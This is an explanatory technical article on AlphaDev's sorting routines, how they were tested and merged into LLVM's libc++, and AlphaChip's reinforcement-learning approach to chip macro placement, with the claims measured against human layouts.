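The human version of a variable sort checks the length of the list and then jumps to a separate sorting network for that length. AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers shares code between the different lengths. If the list has more than two numbers, it sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only has to put that number in its place.

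These routines need jumps, which make a program's length a poor guide to its speed. In a sample of correct programs that sort a fixed count of three to seven numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 or more between length and running time. The correlation was 0.65 for variable sorts of up to three numbers, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. A reward based on length would also have steered AlphaDev away from its solution to a programming contest problem, which used 29 instructions where the human solution had 13 but ran faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

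### When tests amount to a proof

Unlike AlphaTensor's game, which ends in a proof, AlphaDev's evaluator only runs tests, but a finite set of tests can be conclusive for sorting a fixed number of values. AlphaDev's fixed sorts contain no arithmetic and no built-in constants, so they can only compare values and copy them. The lists (3, 5, 2) and (30, 500, −7) have the same order pattern (middle, largest, smallest). Every comparison gives the same result for both lists, so the routine moves their values to the same places. One test for each pattern therefore covers every possible list.

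Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. All three differ in six of these, exactly two are equal in another six, and all three are equal in one. Mankowitz and colleagues tested each candidate routine on every possible ordering, which meant 75 tests for four numbers and 541 for five.

A sorting routine that uses conditional moves should also be tested on lists with equal numbers, because it can sort every list of distinct numbers and still fail on ties. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, tested their routines only on distinct numbers, arguing that this covers all inputs because the order of equal numbers doesn't matter. For a counterexample, suppose that registers X and Y hold two numbers to be sorted and a spare register Z holds 0.

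1. Compare X with Y.
2. If X is smaller, copy X to Z.
3. If X is larger, copy Y to Z.
4. If X is larger, copy X to Y.
5. Copy Z to X.

This program turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2), so it passes every test on distinct numbers. Given (1, 1), it makes none of the conditional moves and returns (0, 1), which loses one of the numbers. Ullrich and Hack's routines may still sort ties correctly. Anyone who wants to use one of their routines for three numbers can check by running it on the seven patterns they left out.

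Testing distinct values is enough if a program consists only of minimum and maximum operations. Raising or lowering values until some are equal, without reversing the order of any pair, gives the same result whether it is done before or after such an operation. A program that sorts 1, 2, 3 from every starting order must therefore also sort 1, 1, 2. Programmers can use this to keep tests short. For example, according to sorting.cr.yp.to (2026), the website of the sorting library djbsort, four tests on distinct values prove that a minimum–maximum program correctly merges any sorted list of three with any sorted list of five.

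A better-known shortcut, the zero-one principle, also fails for conditional moves. Under this principle, a sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 such lists of length four but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). They then proved that the principle holds for programs whose conditional moves meet a condition that a computer can check using only zeros and ones. This reduced the tests for eight numbers from 545,835 to 256, at the risk of excluding some shorter programs. With this shortcut and a version of AlphaDev based on MuZero, the team saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

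The researchers had no comparable guarantee for VarInt, a format that Google uses to store whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one bit that says whether another byte follows. The number 300 takes two bytes, 172 and 2. The decoder subtracts 128 from the first byte to remove the extra bit, leaving 44, then adds 2 × 128 to get 300. The usual decoder checks the extra bit with one instruction and clears it with another. AlphaDev found a single addition that does both. Its decoder has no branches and was about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values.

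The correctness reward for VarInt used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The decoder takes five bytes, which can hold about 1.1 trillion different patterns. Because it also does arithmetic, the argument from order patterns doesn't apply, so a decoder could pass all 80 tests and still be wrong on other inputs. An engineer who wanted to use the decoder would need to test it far more widely or prove it correct.

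### Does one instruction matter?

Mankowitz and colleagues also searched by brute force for three days and reported that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions, but it contains a loop, so the processor may execute some of them several times. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into an index and looks up each number's final position in a small table, using instructions that AlphaDev couldn't use. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed with their own exhaustive search that no program limited to AlphaDev's instructions has fewer than 17.

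Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In tests with two compilers and several processors, AlphaDev's routine took between 6 and 29 per cent longer than Neri's. A programmer who posts as zeux (2023) found that removing the copy alone made no difference to speed. The likely reason, according to Ullrich and Hack, is that many processors can copy between registers by relabelling them, without any calculation, so the instruction needs little beyond the space it takes up and the time to decode it.

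Programs with the same number of instructions can run at very different speeds. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three numbers and timed them all. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds to process the test data and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th, just behind a handwritten version at 6.6. Mankowitz and colleagues found a strong correlation between instruction count and running time, but they compared programs of different lengths, so their result is little help in choosing between programs of the same length. When Ullrich and Hack used the routines inside a complete quicksort, however, AlphaDev's was less than 4 per cent slower than the best.

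### Other ways to find the routines

Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether they could get the same results without reinforcement learning. They built AlphaDev-S, which makes random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and usually keeps a change that reduces a combined penalty for errors and length. They gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had.

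When AlphaDev-S started from an empty program, it never found the shortest fixed sorts or a working variable sort. It examined up to 31 trillion programs, compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev. When it started from a good sorting network, which programmers already had, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five numbers and needed less computing time. For the fixed sorts, learning therefore made up for the lack of a good starting program. AlphaDev still did better on variable sorts, where AlphaDev-S got stuck near its starting point. AlphaDev-S also couldn't optimise for measured time, because it would have had to time the program after every change.

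Ullrich and Hack used neither a neural network nor a starting program. Their search builds programs one instruction at a time, extending the most promising first. It runs each partial program on every ordering of the input and counts how many different arrangements remain. Three numbers start with six possible arrangements, and a finished program leaves only one. The search merges partial programs that behave identically and drops any that have lost one of the numbers or can no longer finish within the permitted length. In its fastest setting, it also drops any partial program with more arrangements left than the best one that is one instruction shorter.

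| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | About 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

Ullrich and Hack used a single ordinary computer, while AlphaDev ran on Google's machine-learning chips. They couldn't rerun AlphaDev because its full code isn't public, so its times come from the published results. The comparison also slightly favors their search at five numbers, where they give the best length as about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, while AlphaDev's best routine has 42 in total. But their search can also prove that a length is impossible. After two weeks it had ruled out every program for four numbers shorter than 28 instructions in total, which explains why AlphaDev only equalled the human benchmark there. They considered only lists without ties, but this result still holds because a program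 that sorts every list must also sort lists of distinct numbers.

The problem was also smaller than some descriptions suggest. Google DeepMind (2023) compares the number of possible instruction sequences with the number of possible games of chess, about 10¹²⁰, and of Go, about 10⁷⁰⁰. Ullrich and Hack count about 10²⁰ possible programs of the minimum length for three numbers, and about 10⁷¹ of the length they give for five. That is still too many to try one by one. Ullrich and Hack tried general-purpose constraint solvers, planning programs and an established random-search tool, but none produced a routine for four numbers, even given a week. Their own search succeeded because they built knowledge about sorting into it. AlphaDev needed less of that knowledge but far more computing power.

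Language models offer another approach. *SuperCoder* (2025) tested 23 of them on 8,072 assembly programs that a standard compiler had already optimised, and most achieved no meaningful speed-up. After further training with reinforcement learning, one model reached a test pass rate of 95 per cent, and its programs ran 1.46 times as fast as the compiler's on average. A sorting routine has to pass every test, so a programmer using such a model would still need an exhaustive check like AlphaDev's.

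## What happened when the routines entered the C++ library?

C++ programmers sort a list by calling std::sort. Each standard library implements this function in C++ source code that has to work on every processor the library supports. AlphaDev's routines were assembly instructions for one family of processors, so Mankowitz's team translated them into C++ and submitted the result to libc++, the standard library of LLVM, an open-source project for compilers and related tools.

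### From assembly to C++

The C++ version is built from two functions. `__cond_swap` is an ordinary comparator that puts two values in order. `__partially_sorted_swap` contains AlphaDev's swap move and puts three values in order if the last two are already sorted. Both choose between values with conditional expressions, which compilers usually turn into conditional moves, though C++ doesn't require this.

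Kutenin (2022), a Google engineer, shows in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* that the first function takes four instructions and the second takes seven. Sorting three numbers uses each function once, which with loads and stores gives the 17 instructions of AlphaDev's routine. Sorting five numbers uses each function three times, for 33 instructions, and ten loads and stores bring the total to 43. The routine for four numbers stays at 28 because the shortcut does not fit in any optimal network for four numbers.

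AlphaDev's best routine for sorting five numbers, by the game's measure, had 42 instructions. For the library, Mankowitz and colleagues chose a 43-instruction one, also found by AlphaDev, because it led to more efficient C++.

### The review

Marco Gelmi, one of Mankowitz's co-authors, submitted the patch on 24 January 2022 under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). He wrote that reinforcement learning had generated the functions, but did not name AlphaDev or explain the method. He also reported faster sorting on Intel, AMD and Arm processors in tests on lists of 1 to 262,144 random integers.

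Two days later a reviewer, Nikolas Klauser (2022), said the results for lists of four were generally "pretty bad" and asked whether Gelmi could improve them. Another reviewer, Arthur O'Dwyer (2022), had noticed this too. He assumed that nobody much cares how fast std::sort handles four elements or fewer, and thought it worth losing some speed there to gain some on large lists. Both reviewers added that they had not yet studied the code closely.

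Klauser also asked why the patch covered only integers, since floating-point numbers (the usual format for fractions) seemed likely to benefit too. The library now uses the routines for both.

In February, O'Dwyer objected that the code made needless copies of the comparator, a function that the caller can supply to decide which of two elements comes first. LLVM already had a test meant to catch such copying, so he asked why it hadn't failed and requested an addition to it. Four days later, Gelmi submitted a revision that changed the test. AlphaDev's game could not have penalised this fault, because its assembly routines only compared plain numbers and had no comparator to copy.

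Klauser committed the patch on 8 April 2022, about ten weeks after Gelmi had submitted it. By then it had grown from one changed file to four: the sorting code, the benchmarks and two sets of tests. The commit message in LLVM's repository (2022) lists Klauser and Louis Dionne, who maintains libc++, among those who approved it.

### How much faster was it?

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new code was up to 70 per cent faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is smaller for long lists because most of the sorting time goes into splitting the list, and relatively little into sorting the short pieces at the end.

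These figures compare the new routines with libc++'s old ones, which had many jumps that depended on the data, so they combine the benefits of removing those jumps and of AlphaDev's shortcut. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both. Kutenin puts the gain claimed in the review at 2 to 3 per cent for integers and attributes most of it to removing the jumps. He expected no visible difference from cutting 18 instructions to 17, or 46 to 43.

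The timings by zeux and by Ullrich and Hack support him. Codish and colleagues reported the speed of branchless sorting networks in 2015, so LLVM could probably have gotten most of the improvement years earlier from a human-written network.

### Which sorts use the routines

The library uses the branchless routines only for lists that meet several conditions. In the current code, LLVM requires all of the following:

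- The elements are of a built-in arithmetic type, such as whole numbers, floating-point numbers or single characters.
- Each element is small enough to copy cheaply, which in practice means 64 bits or fewer.
- The elements sit next to each other in memory.
- The comparator is the library's own "less than" or "greater than".

The library sorts any other list with the older code, which contains jumps. Branchless code copies values whether or not they need to move, which is quick for a number but slow for a long piece of text. A complicated comparator may contain jumps of its own, so the sort would still not be free of them. The library recognises simple comparators by type, so it also uses the older code when a programmer writes a new function that only returns a < b.

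Even for a list that qualifies, std::sort calls the routines only at certain points. It uses them directly on lists of three to five numbers. It sorts lists of six to 23 with insertion sort, which moves each element left until it is in place. For longer lists, it uses a version of quicksort, which picks an element, the pivot, and moves smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other. It then treats each side as a new list, so the routines also sort the pieces that end up with three to five numbers.

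### Working through the code

To sort (3, 2, 1), the library first runs `__cond_swap` on the last two positions. Since 2 is not less than 1, the function swaps them, giving (3, 1, 2). The library then runs `__partially_sorted_swap` on all three positions, here called x, y and z.

The table is a hand trace of the published code. The middle column shows the normal case, and the right-hand column shows what happens if a programmer skips `__cond_swap` and runs the second function alone on (3, 2, 1), whose last two values are in the wrong order.

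| Step | Starting from (3, 1, 2) | Starting from (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is z less than x? | 2 < 3, yes | 1 < 3, yes |
| Copy the smaller of x and z to a spare variable, t | t = 2 | t = 1 |
| Put the larger of x and z in z | z = 3 | z = 3 |
| Is t less than y? | 2 < 1, no | 1 < 2, yes |
| If yes, leave x alone; if no, copy y to x | x = 1 | x = 3 |
| If yes, leave y alone; if no, copy t to y | y = 2 | y = 2 |
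| Result | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 3) |

In the right-hand column, the list has lost its 1 and gained a second 3. The mistake comes from leaving x alone when t is less than y. If y ≤ z, a t less than y must have come from x, so x already holds the smallest value and leaving it alone is correct. If y is greater than z, however, t may hold the only remaining copy of z's value, which the function then discards.

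AlphaDev's shortcut is therefore correct only when the last two values are already in order. LLVM's developers state this assumption in a comment above the function, but the function does not check it. The routine for five numbers calls the function three times, and each time an earlier step has put the last two values in order. A maintainer who rearranged those steps could break the routine without a compiler warning. Running the routine on the 541 order patterns for five numbers would still expose the error, since the C++ version also only compares and copies values.

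### Changes since 2022

LLVM at first kept two sets of sorting functions under different names. One set always used jumps. The other used the branchless code for lists that qualified and called the first set for the rest. Klauser merged the two sets on 27 August 2024 as part of a general simplification, according to LLVM's change log. Dionne reversed the change on 20 September because it had slowed some sorting, and Klauser restored it on 30 October. Klauser (2024) explains in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* that the change made small lists slower to sort but also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones, so he judged it worthwhile overall.

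Judging from the code, the gain on large lists may come from how std::sort chooses a pivot. It sorts three elements and takes the middle one, and for lists of more than 128 elements it does this four times at each split. Before the simplification, this step always used the code with jumps. Afterwards, the compiler picked the branchless version whenever the list qualified. If this is the explanation, AlphaDev's three-number routine became more useful when a maintainer simplified the surrounding code and thereby extended the routine to choosing pivots, which Gelmi's patch had not done.

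The simplification also relaxed the size limit. LLVM's earlier code accepted only numbers that took up no more memory than an address, which excluded 64-bit numbers on 32-bit machines.

Both functions and all three routines are still in the 2026 version of LLVM's sorting code. They compare and copy values in the same sequence as before. The file's comments don't mention AlphaDev or machine learning.

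### How callers come to depend on a library

The C++ standard requires std::sort to put elements in order but doesn't specify the relative order of elements that compare as equal. If a program sorts the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) by their first number only, either order is correct, and a new version of the library may return a different one from the old. Kutenin quotes Hyrum's Law, an observation named after the engineer Hyrum Wright: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, even those its documentation doesn't guarantee.

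Kutenin and his colleagues ran into the problem when they prepared to replace Google's sorting algorithm. Many of Google's tests compared a program's complete output with a saved copy, so they failed if two equal elements changed places. To find hidden dependence on the order of equal elements, the engineers shuffled each list before sorting it. A correct program should not be affected, but a couple of thousand tests relied on how the old algorithm treated equal elements. Fixing them took about a year. In a few places the engineers had to keep a copy of the old algorithm so that teams could switch later. They also found several hundred bugs, some of them serious, in programs that used the sorting functions.

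Gelmi's patch largely escaped this problem because it affects only plain numbers. If a list contains two 7s, no caller can tell whether they have changed places. (Floating-point arithmetic has one exception, because it stores zero and minus zero differently but treats them as equal.)

### The bitset optimisation

In March 2022, while Gelmi's patch was still under review, another Google engineer, Nilay Vaish, proposed a change unrelated to AlphaDev. *Modify std::sort* (Vaish, 2022) rewrote the step that splits a list around the pivot, using a published algorithm called BlockQuicksort. The old code took one of two branches after every comparison. The new code compares 64 elements with the pivot, records the results as the bits of a single 64-bit number (a bitset), and then moves the elements that are on the wrong side.

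The gains on long random lists were far larger than AlphaDev's. Sorting 262,144 random 32-bit integers took 52 per cent less time. The same change slowed some easy cases. A list of that length took 45 per cent longer than before if it was already in ascending order, and almost twice as long if every element was equal. Vaish's patch also revised the algorithm for other types, such as text.

That patch caused trouble for callers with faulty comparators. The C++ standard requires a comparator to be a strict weak ordering, which Kutenin sets out as four rules:

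1. No element comes before itself.
2. If a comes before b, then b does not come before a.
3. If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
4. If a and b are tied, and b and c are tied, then a and c are tied. (Two elements are tied if neither comes before the other.)

A programmer who writes "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" breaks the first two rules. Suppose the list to be sorted is 24 fives. In the current code, std::sort takes a five as the pivot and steps right for as long as each element comes before it. With "less than", it stops at once because 5 is not less than 5, but with "less than or equal to", every five passes the test and the search runs off the end of the list. It then keeps reading memory until it finds a value greater than 5. This out-of-bounds read can crash the program or bring unrelated data into the list. With 23 fives, the same mistake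 does no harm because insertion sort checks where the list begins, so testing only short lists would not reveal it.

The library leaves out such checks to save time, relying on the comparator to stop the search. Dionne (2023) reports in *Revert the bitset sort optimization* that he and his colleagues ran into problems after adopting a version of libc++ with Vaish's patch. He first tried disabling one part of the patch, but only removing all of it reliably fixed the problems. LLVM 16 had already come out, but he removed the optimisation from that release series. He kept it in the main code for LLVM 17 to allow time for a proper solution.

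Kutenin pointed out in the discussion that the old algorithm could also read out of bounds. With a comparator that always returned true, it worked on 30 simple elements and crashed on 31. The new algorithm only reached the unchecked code with shorter lists, so removing the new algorithm would hide the problem for some callers without solving it. Dionne accepted this. He wrote that faulty comparators were technically the callers' responsibility, but their programs seemed to work with the old algorithm, and he did not want to break those programs without giving the callers a way to find the fault.

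AlphaDev's routines can't fail in this way, whatever the comparator returns, because they have no search loop and touch only the three, four or five positions they receive. They can still be given an invalid ordering. Floating-point numbers include a value called NaN ("not a number") for the results of operations such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither less than nor greater than any other value, so it ties with both 1 and 2, which do not tie with each other. This breaks the fourth rule even under the library's own "less than". Working through the three-number routine with a NaN in each position in turn shows that it keeps all three values and leaves the other two in order.

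### Checks for faulty comparators

Dionne addressed the problem in LLVM 17 by adding assertions, checks that stop a program when a condition is false. *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort* (Dionne, 2023) places one at each point where the algorithm relies on the comparator to keep it inside the list. With assertions switched on, the program sorting 24 fives would stop at the end of the list and print a message that the comparator may be invalid.

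Assertions were off by default, and Dionne estimated that 99.9 per cent of users left them off. For those users, the assertion gave no protection and instead let the compiler assume that the search would stay inside the list. In his benchmarks, the new version took about 4 per cent longer to sort 1,024 random 32-bit integers and 2 per cent longer for 262,144. Sorting floating-point numbers became slightly faster, so part of the difference may be noise.

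Even this patch broke some people's code, and LLVM's change log shows that Dionne added a workaround in May 2023 to give them time to adapt. In June, Kutenin added a more thorough check of the comparator itself. Since January 2024, LLVM has had three kinds of check. The assertions against out-of-bounds reads are fast enough for a mode meant for everyday use. A debugging mode adds the other two. One calls the comparator again after each comparison with the two elements swapped, to catch violations of the second rule, and the other tests up to 100 elements of the sorted list against the full set of rules. The limit saves time, because the most direct way to check a whole list is to test every group of three elements, and a list of 1,000 has about 166 million such groups.

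## How does AlphaChip lay out a chip?

AlphaChip places a processor's largest components, and engineers then build the rest of the layout around them. It produces part of the plan for a physical object, whereas AlphaTensor and AlphaDev produce formulas and code.

### Macros, standard cells and wires

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of modules, such as a memory controller or a compute unit, and lay out each one separately. They describe in code what a module must do, and a synthesis tool turns the code into a netlist, which lists the module's components and the connections between them but not where the components go. Each connection, or net, joins two or more components.

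Macros are large components that usually hold memory, and a module can have a few hundred of them. Standard cells are tiny logic gates, and a module has millions. Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that a standard cell is so small that older programs can treat it as a point and find a nearly optimal place for it. Macros are too big to treat as points, so engineers traditionally arranged them by hand, over weeks or months of trial and error with commercial software. If nothing worked, they asked the module's designers to change the code.

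*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes macro placement as the foundation for every later step. If an engineer puts a large memory macro in the middle of a module, logic gates that exchange signals may have to sit on opposite sides of it, connected by long wires. Signals take longer to travel along long wires, so they may reach the next gate too late for the clock tick. Long wires also use more power. If too many of them must pass through the same gap between macros, some have to take a detour, which makes them even longer.

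### The floor-planning game

The game starts with an empty grid. The program allows up to 128 rows and 128 columns, and Mirhoseini and colleagues used about 30 of each on average. A move puts the centre of one macro on a grid cell. The largest macros go first because they might not fit later. The team considered letting the network choose the order too, but this would have made the game much harder, and the simple rule worked well enough.

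Before each move, a program works out which cells are legal. A macro may not overlap another one, and no grid cell may become more than 60 per cent full. Engineers can reserve an area by marking it as already full. The program then masks the illegal cells by setting their probabilities to zero. Suppose the policy network gives five cells the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another macro already covers the first. The program masks the first cell and scales up the other four probabilities so that they add up to 1, which raises the second cell's probability to 0.5.

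Once all the macros are in place, a conventional method adds the standard cells. Placing millions of them after every game would take too long, so a program groups them into a few thousand clusters beforehand. The placement method treats each connection as a spring that pulls two components together, makes overlapping components push each other apart, and moves the clusters in the direction of the combined force. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for this step because it gives better results.

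The network gets a score only at the end of each game, so a game with 200 macros gives it one number as feedback on 200 decisions. Chen and colleagues attribute the large number of games AlphaChip needs to this. A later system, MaskPlace, gives a reward after each macro is placed, based on how much wire the placement adds.

### The proxy score

Mirhoseini and colleagues define the score as

R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

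Wirelength here is an estimate called half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the net has to join, and adds its width to its height:

HPWL = (largest x − smallest x + 1) + (largest y − smallest y + 1)

For example, a net might join three pins, in column 2, row 3; column 7, row 4; and column 4, row 9. The columns run from 2 to 7, which gives 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. The rows run from 3 to 9, which gives 9 − 3 + 1 = 7. The estimate is 6 + 7 = 13. If the player moves the third pin from row 9 to row 5, the rows run only from 3 to 5 and the estimate falls to 6 + 3 = 9.

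For a net with two or three pins, the rectangle's half-perimeter (its width plus its height) is the shortest possible wire length, apart from the 1s that the formula adds. Nets with more pins can need more wire than this. For example, four pins at the corners of a square need wire equal to three of its sides, but the half-perimeter covers only two. The program therefore multiplies each net's estimate by a factor that grows with the number of pins, then adds up the results and scales the total.

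Congestion measures how crowded the wires are. The program draws a simple route for each net and adds up how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, keeping horizontal and vertical wires separate. It then averages the highest tenth of these values, since an average over the whole grid could hide severe congestion in one corner. Density measures how full the grid cells are.

Wirelength has the most influence on the score because of the weights. Suppose a layout has a scaled wirelength of 0.10, a congestion of 0.9 and a density of 0.5. Its score is −(0.10 + 0.009 + 0.005) = −0.114. Cutting congestion by a third, to 0.6, would improve the score by 0.003, the same amount as shortening the wires by 3 per cent.

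Someone has to choose these weights, and the best choice can vary. When Mirhoseini and colleagues tried several congestion weights on one module, 0.1, ten times the weight in their main experiments, gave the best balance in the final results. Goldie and colleagues say that the congestion and density terms may need adjusting for older manufacturing processes. In the newest processes, wiring problems start at lower densities.

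### How the network reads a netlist

Chip modules differ in size, number of macros and wiring, unlike chess, where the board and the kinds of piece never change. AlphaChip therefore uses a graph neural network, which works on any set of components and links.

The network starts with a few facts about each macro or cluster, such as its type, width, height and position, and turns them into a list of 32 numbers. It then computes new numbers for each link from those of the two components the link joins, and gives each component the average of its links' numbers. It repeats these two steps, and each round spreads information one link further. If A connects to B and B connects to C, A's numbers reflect C after two rounds.

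The team first trained this network to predict a layout's scores for wirelength and congestion. They collected 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five modules from Google's TPU chips, and saved them at different stages of training so that the collection included both bad and good ones. They then removed the network's final layer and used the rest as the front end of the policy and value networks.

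### Practising on earlier chips

The team next pre-trained the policy by having it play the game on 20 TPU modules for 48 hours. They then trained it further on each new module, stopping early if two hours passed without meaningful improvement.

Training on more modules produced better layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared training sets of two, five and 20 modules, and the policy trained on 20 produced the best layouts of an unfamiliar module. The policy trained on two soon became too specialised, and its layouts of the unfamiliar module got worse. On Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, Goldie and colleagues say an untrained policy needed 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained one achieved in six.

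Both stages use proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. For each move, the program calculates two quantities. The advantage, A, is the amount by which the result beat the value network's prediction. The ratio, r, is the move's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training then tries to increase the average of

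min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. Suppose the value network predicted −0.12 and the finished layout scored −0.10, so A is 0.02. The old policy gave the move a probability of 0.20. If ε is 0.2, a common setting, the formula rewards the program for raising that probability to 0.24 but no further.

The trained policy tends to put macros that pass data to one another close together, and it often arranges macros in a ring around the standard cells. On one TPU module, this arrangement used 55.42 metres of wire, compared with 57.07 metres in the human design.

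Some later systems combine a learned policy with look-ahead, which AlphaChip lacks. For example, *RollPlace* (2026) uses Monte Carlo search to improve macro placement.

### From layout to silicon

When the game ends, a program shifts each macro slightly to line up with the chip's power supply grid. In Google's first production run, engineers also used simulated annealing, mainly to choose each macro's orientation, which the game leaves out. This search method makes random changes and sometimes accepts bad ones to avoid getting stuck. It shortened the wires by about 1 per cent and brought the average total time to eight hours. The engineers later replaced it with a simpler step that takes a few minutes.

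The engineers then freeze the macros and hand the layout to commercial design software. It places the individual standard cells, plans approximate routes for the wires and measures the result. A flow diagram from ISPD, a conference on the physical design of chips, puts this at four to eight hours, compared with about a second for one round of the game. The quantities that matter from here on are:

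| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | How late the latest signal arrives |
| Total negative slack | The combined lateness of all late signals |
| Area | How much silicon the components take up |
| Power | How much electricity the module uses |
| Routed wirelength | The length of the wires along their planned routes |
| Congestion | How far the wires exceed the space available for them |
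| Design-rule violations | Places where the layout breaks the manufacturer's rules, such as wires too close together |

AlphaChip's score estimates only two of the quantities in this list, wirelength and congestion. The design software calculates the first six after it places the cells and plans the routes. Engineers can count the design-rule violations only after detailed routing, which fixes the exact path of every wire. Chen and colleagues used commercial software for some of their tests and took others through detailed routing with OpenROAD, an open-source alternative.

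Google's team sent the TPU design in the 2021 paper to another company, which did the detailed wire routing, built the network that distributes the clock signal and made further timing corrections. Mirhoseini and colleagues don't name the company. Tom's Hardware reports in *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* that Broadcom was Google's only silicon design partner for TPUs from 2015 until MediaTek joined in December 2025.

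Before manufacturing begins, engineers run sign-off checks. They recalculate the timing under different temperatures and voltages, confirm that the wiring matches the netlist, and look for remaining design-rule violations. They correct whatever fails and send the finished files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory (TSMC's for the 2026 TPUs) uses the files to make masks for printing the circuit onto silicon. The manufacturer then tests the chips and rejects defective ones. Moving a macro after tape-out requires new masks and new chips.

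This process should stop a layout that breaks a rule or misses its timing target. But a layout that meets every target while using more power or area than necessary will pass, and every chip made from it will have the same inefficiency.

### The original claims

The team first published the method in April 2020 in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which claimed that the method's layouts were "superior or comparable" to those of human experts. The 2021 paper repeated the claim for all key measures and said the method took less than six hours.

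Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU modules that the policy had not practised on. They compared its layouts with those in the previous TPU, which Google's engineers had refined over several months. The team evaluated AlphaChip's layouts with commercial software. The TPU engineers supplied figures for their own layouts from the same kind of software, possibly a slightly different version. Each cell of the table gives the human result first, then AlphaChip's, and lower numbers are better throughout.

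| Module | Worst slack (picoseconds) | Total slack (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wirelength (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

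AlphaChip's worst slack was better than that of the human layouts on all five modules, but its total slack was poorer on three. It used less power on three modules and less wire on three, and where it used more, the difference was under 2 per cent. It improved most clearly on module 2, where it also reduced the area by 16 per cent. Horizontal congestion was higher than in the human layouts on four modules, but always below 1 per cent, the level at which the team considered a layout unusable. "Superior or comparable" fairly describes the power, area and wirelength figures, but not total slack.

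The six hours cover the extra training on the new module. They exclude the 48 hours of pre-training, which serves many modules, and the commercial software's run afterwards. The months that engineers spent on their layouts included many rounds with that software.

The paper also compared AlphaChip with two other automatic methods. RePlAce, a leading academic program, took less than an hour on a single processor, but the team judged three of its five layouts unusable because of late signals or congestion. The team had not switched on RePlAce's option for optimising timing. Simulated annealing ran for 18 hours and produced layouts with, on average, 14.4 per cent more wire and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's, though this comparison used the proxy measures rather than the commercial software's measurements.

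Goldie and colleagues later described an unpublished Google study from May 2020 that compared AlphaChip with commercial layout programs and human designers. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU modules ranked the competing layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 modules to four, with three ties, and another by 15 to one, with four ties. It came first more often than the human designers. Google says its software licences forbid it to publish such comparisons in full, so outsiders can't check the study. Other researchers have disputed AlphaChip's advantage.

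### Where Google says it has used AlphaChip

Nearly everything known about AlphaChip's use comes from Google. The layout counts in this table are from Goldie and colleagues. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* gives the wire savings from Google's charts.

| Chip | Date | Modules laid out by AlphaChip | Wire saved compared with human layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Taped out August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
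| TPU v5p | Taped out September 2021 | 15 | – |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | Taped out October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |
| Axion (general-purpose processor) | Adopted March 2024 | 7 | – |

These counts refer to modules, so AlphaChip did not lay out a whole chip. Google's announcement gives no figures for timing or power, and AlphaChip's score gives the most weight to wirelength. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human designers on the measurements, because the engineers had to avoid unnecessary risks.

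In a later post on Google's blog, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, Marini (2025) writes that AlphaChip produced "superior layouts" for the three most recent TPU generations at the time, including Ironwood, the seventh, but doesn't say how many modules it handled. Google announced the eighth generation, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, in April 2026. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat says Google designed them in partnership with Google DeepMind but doesn't mention AlphaChip.

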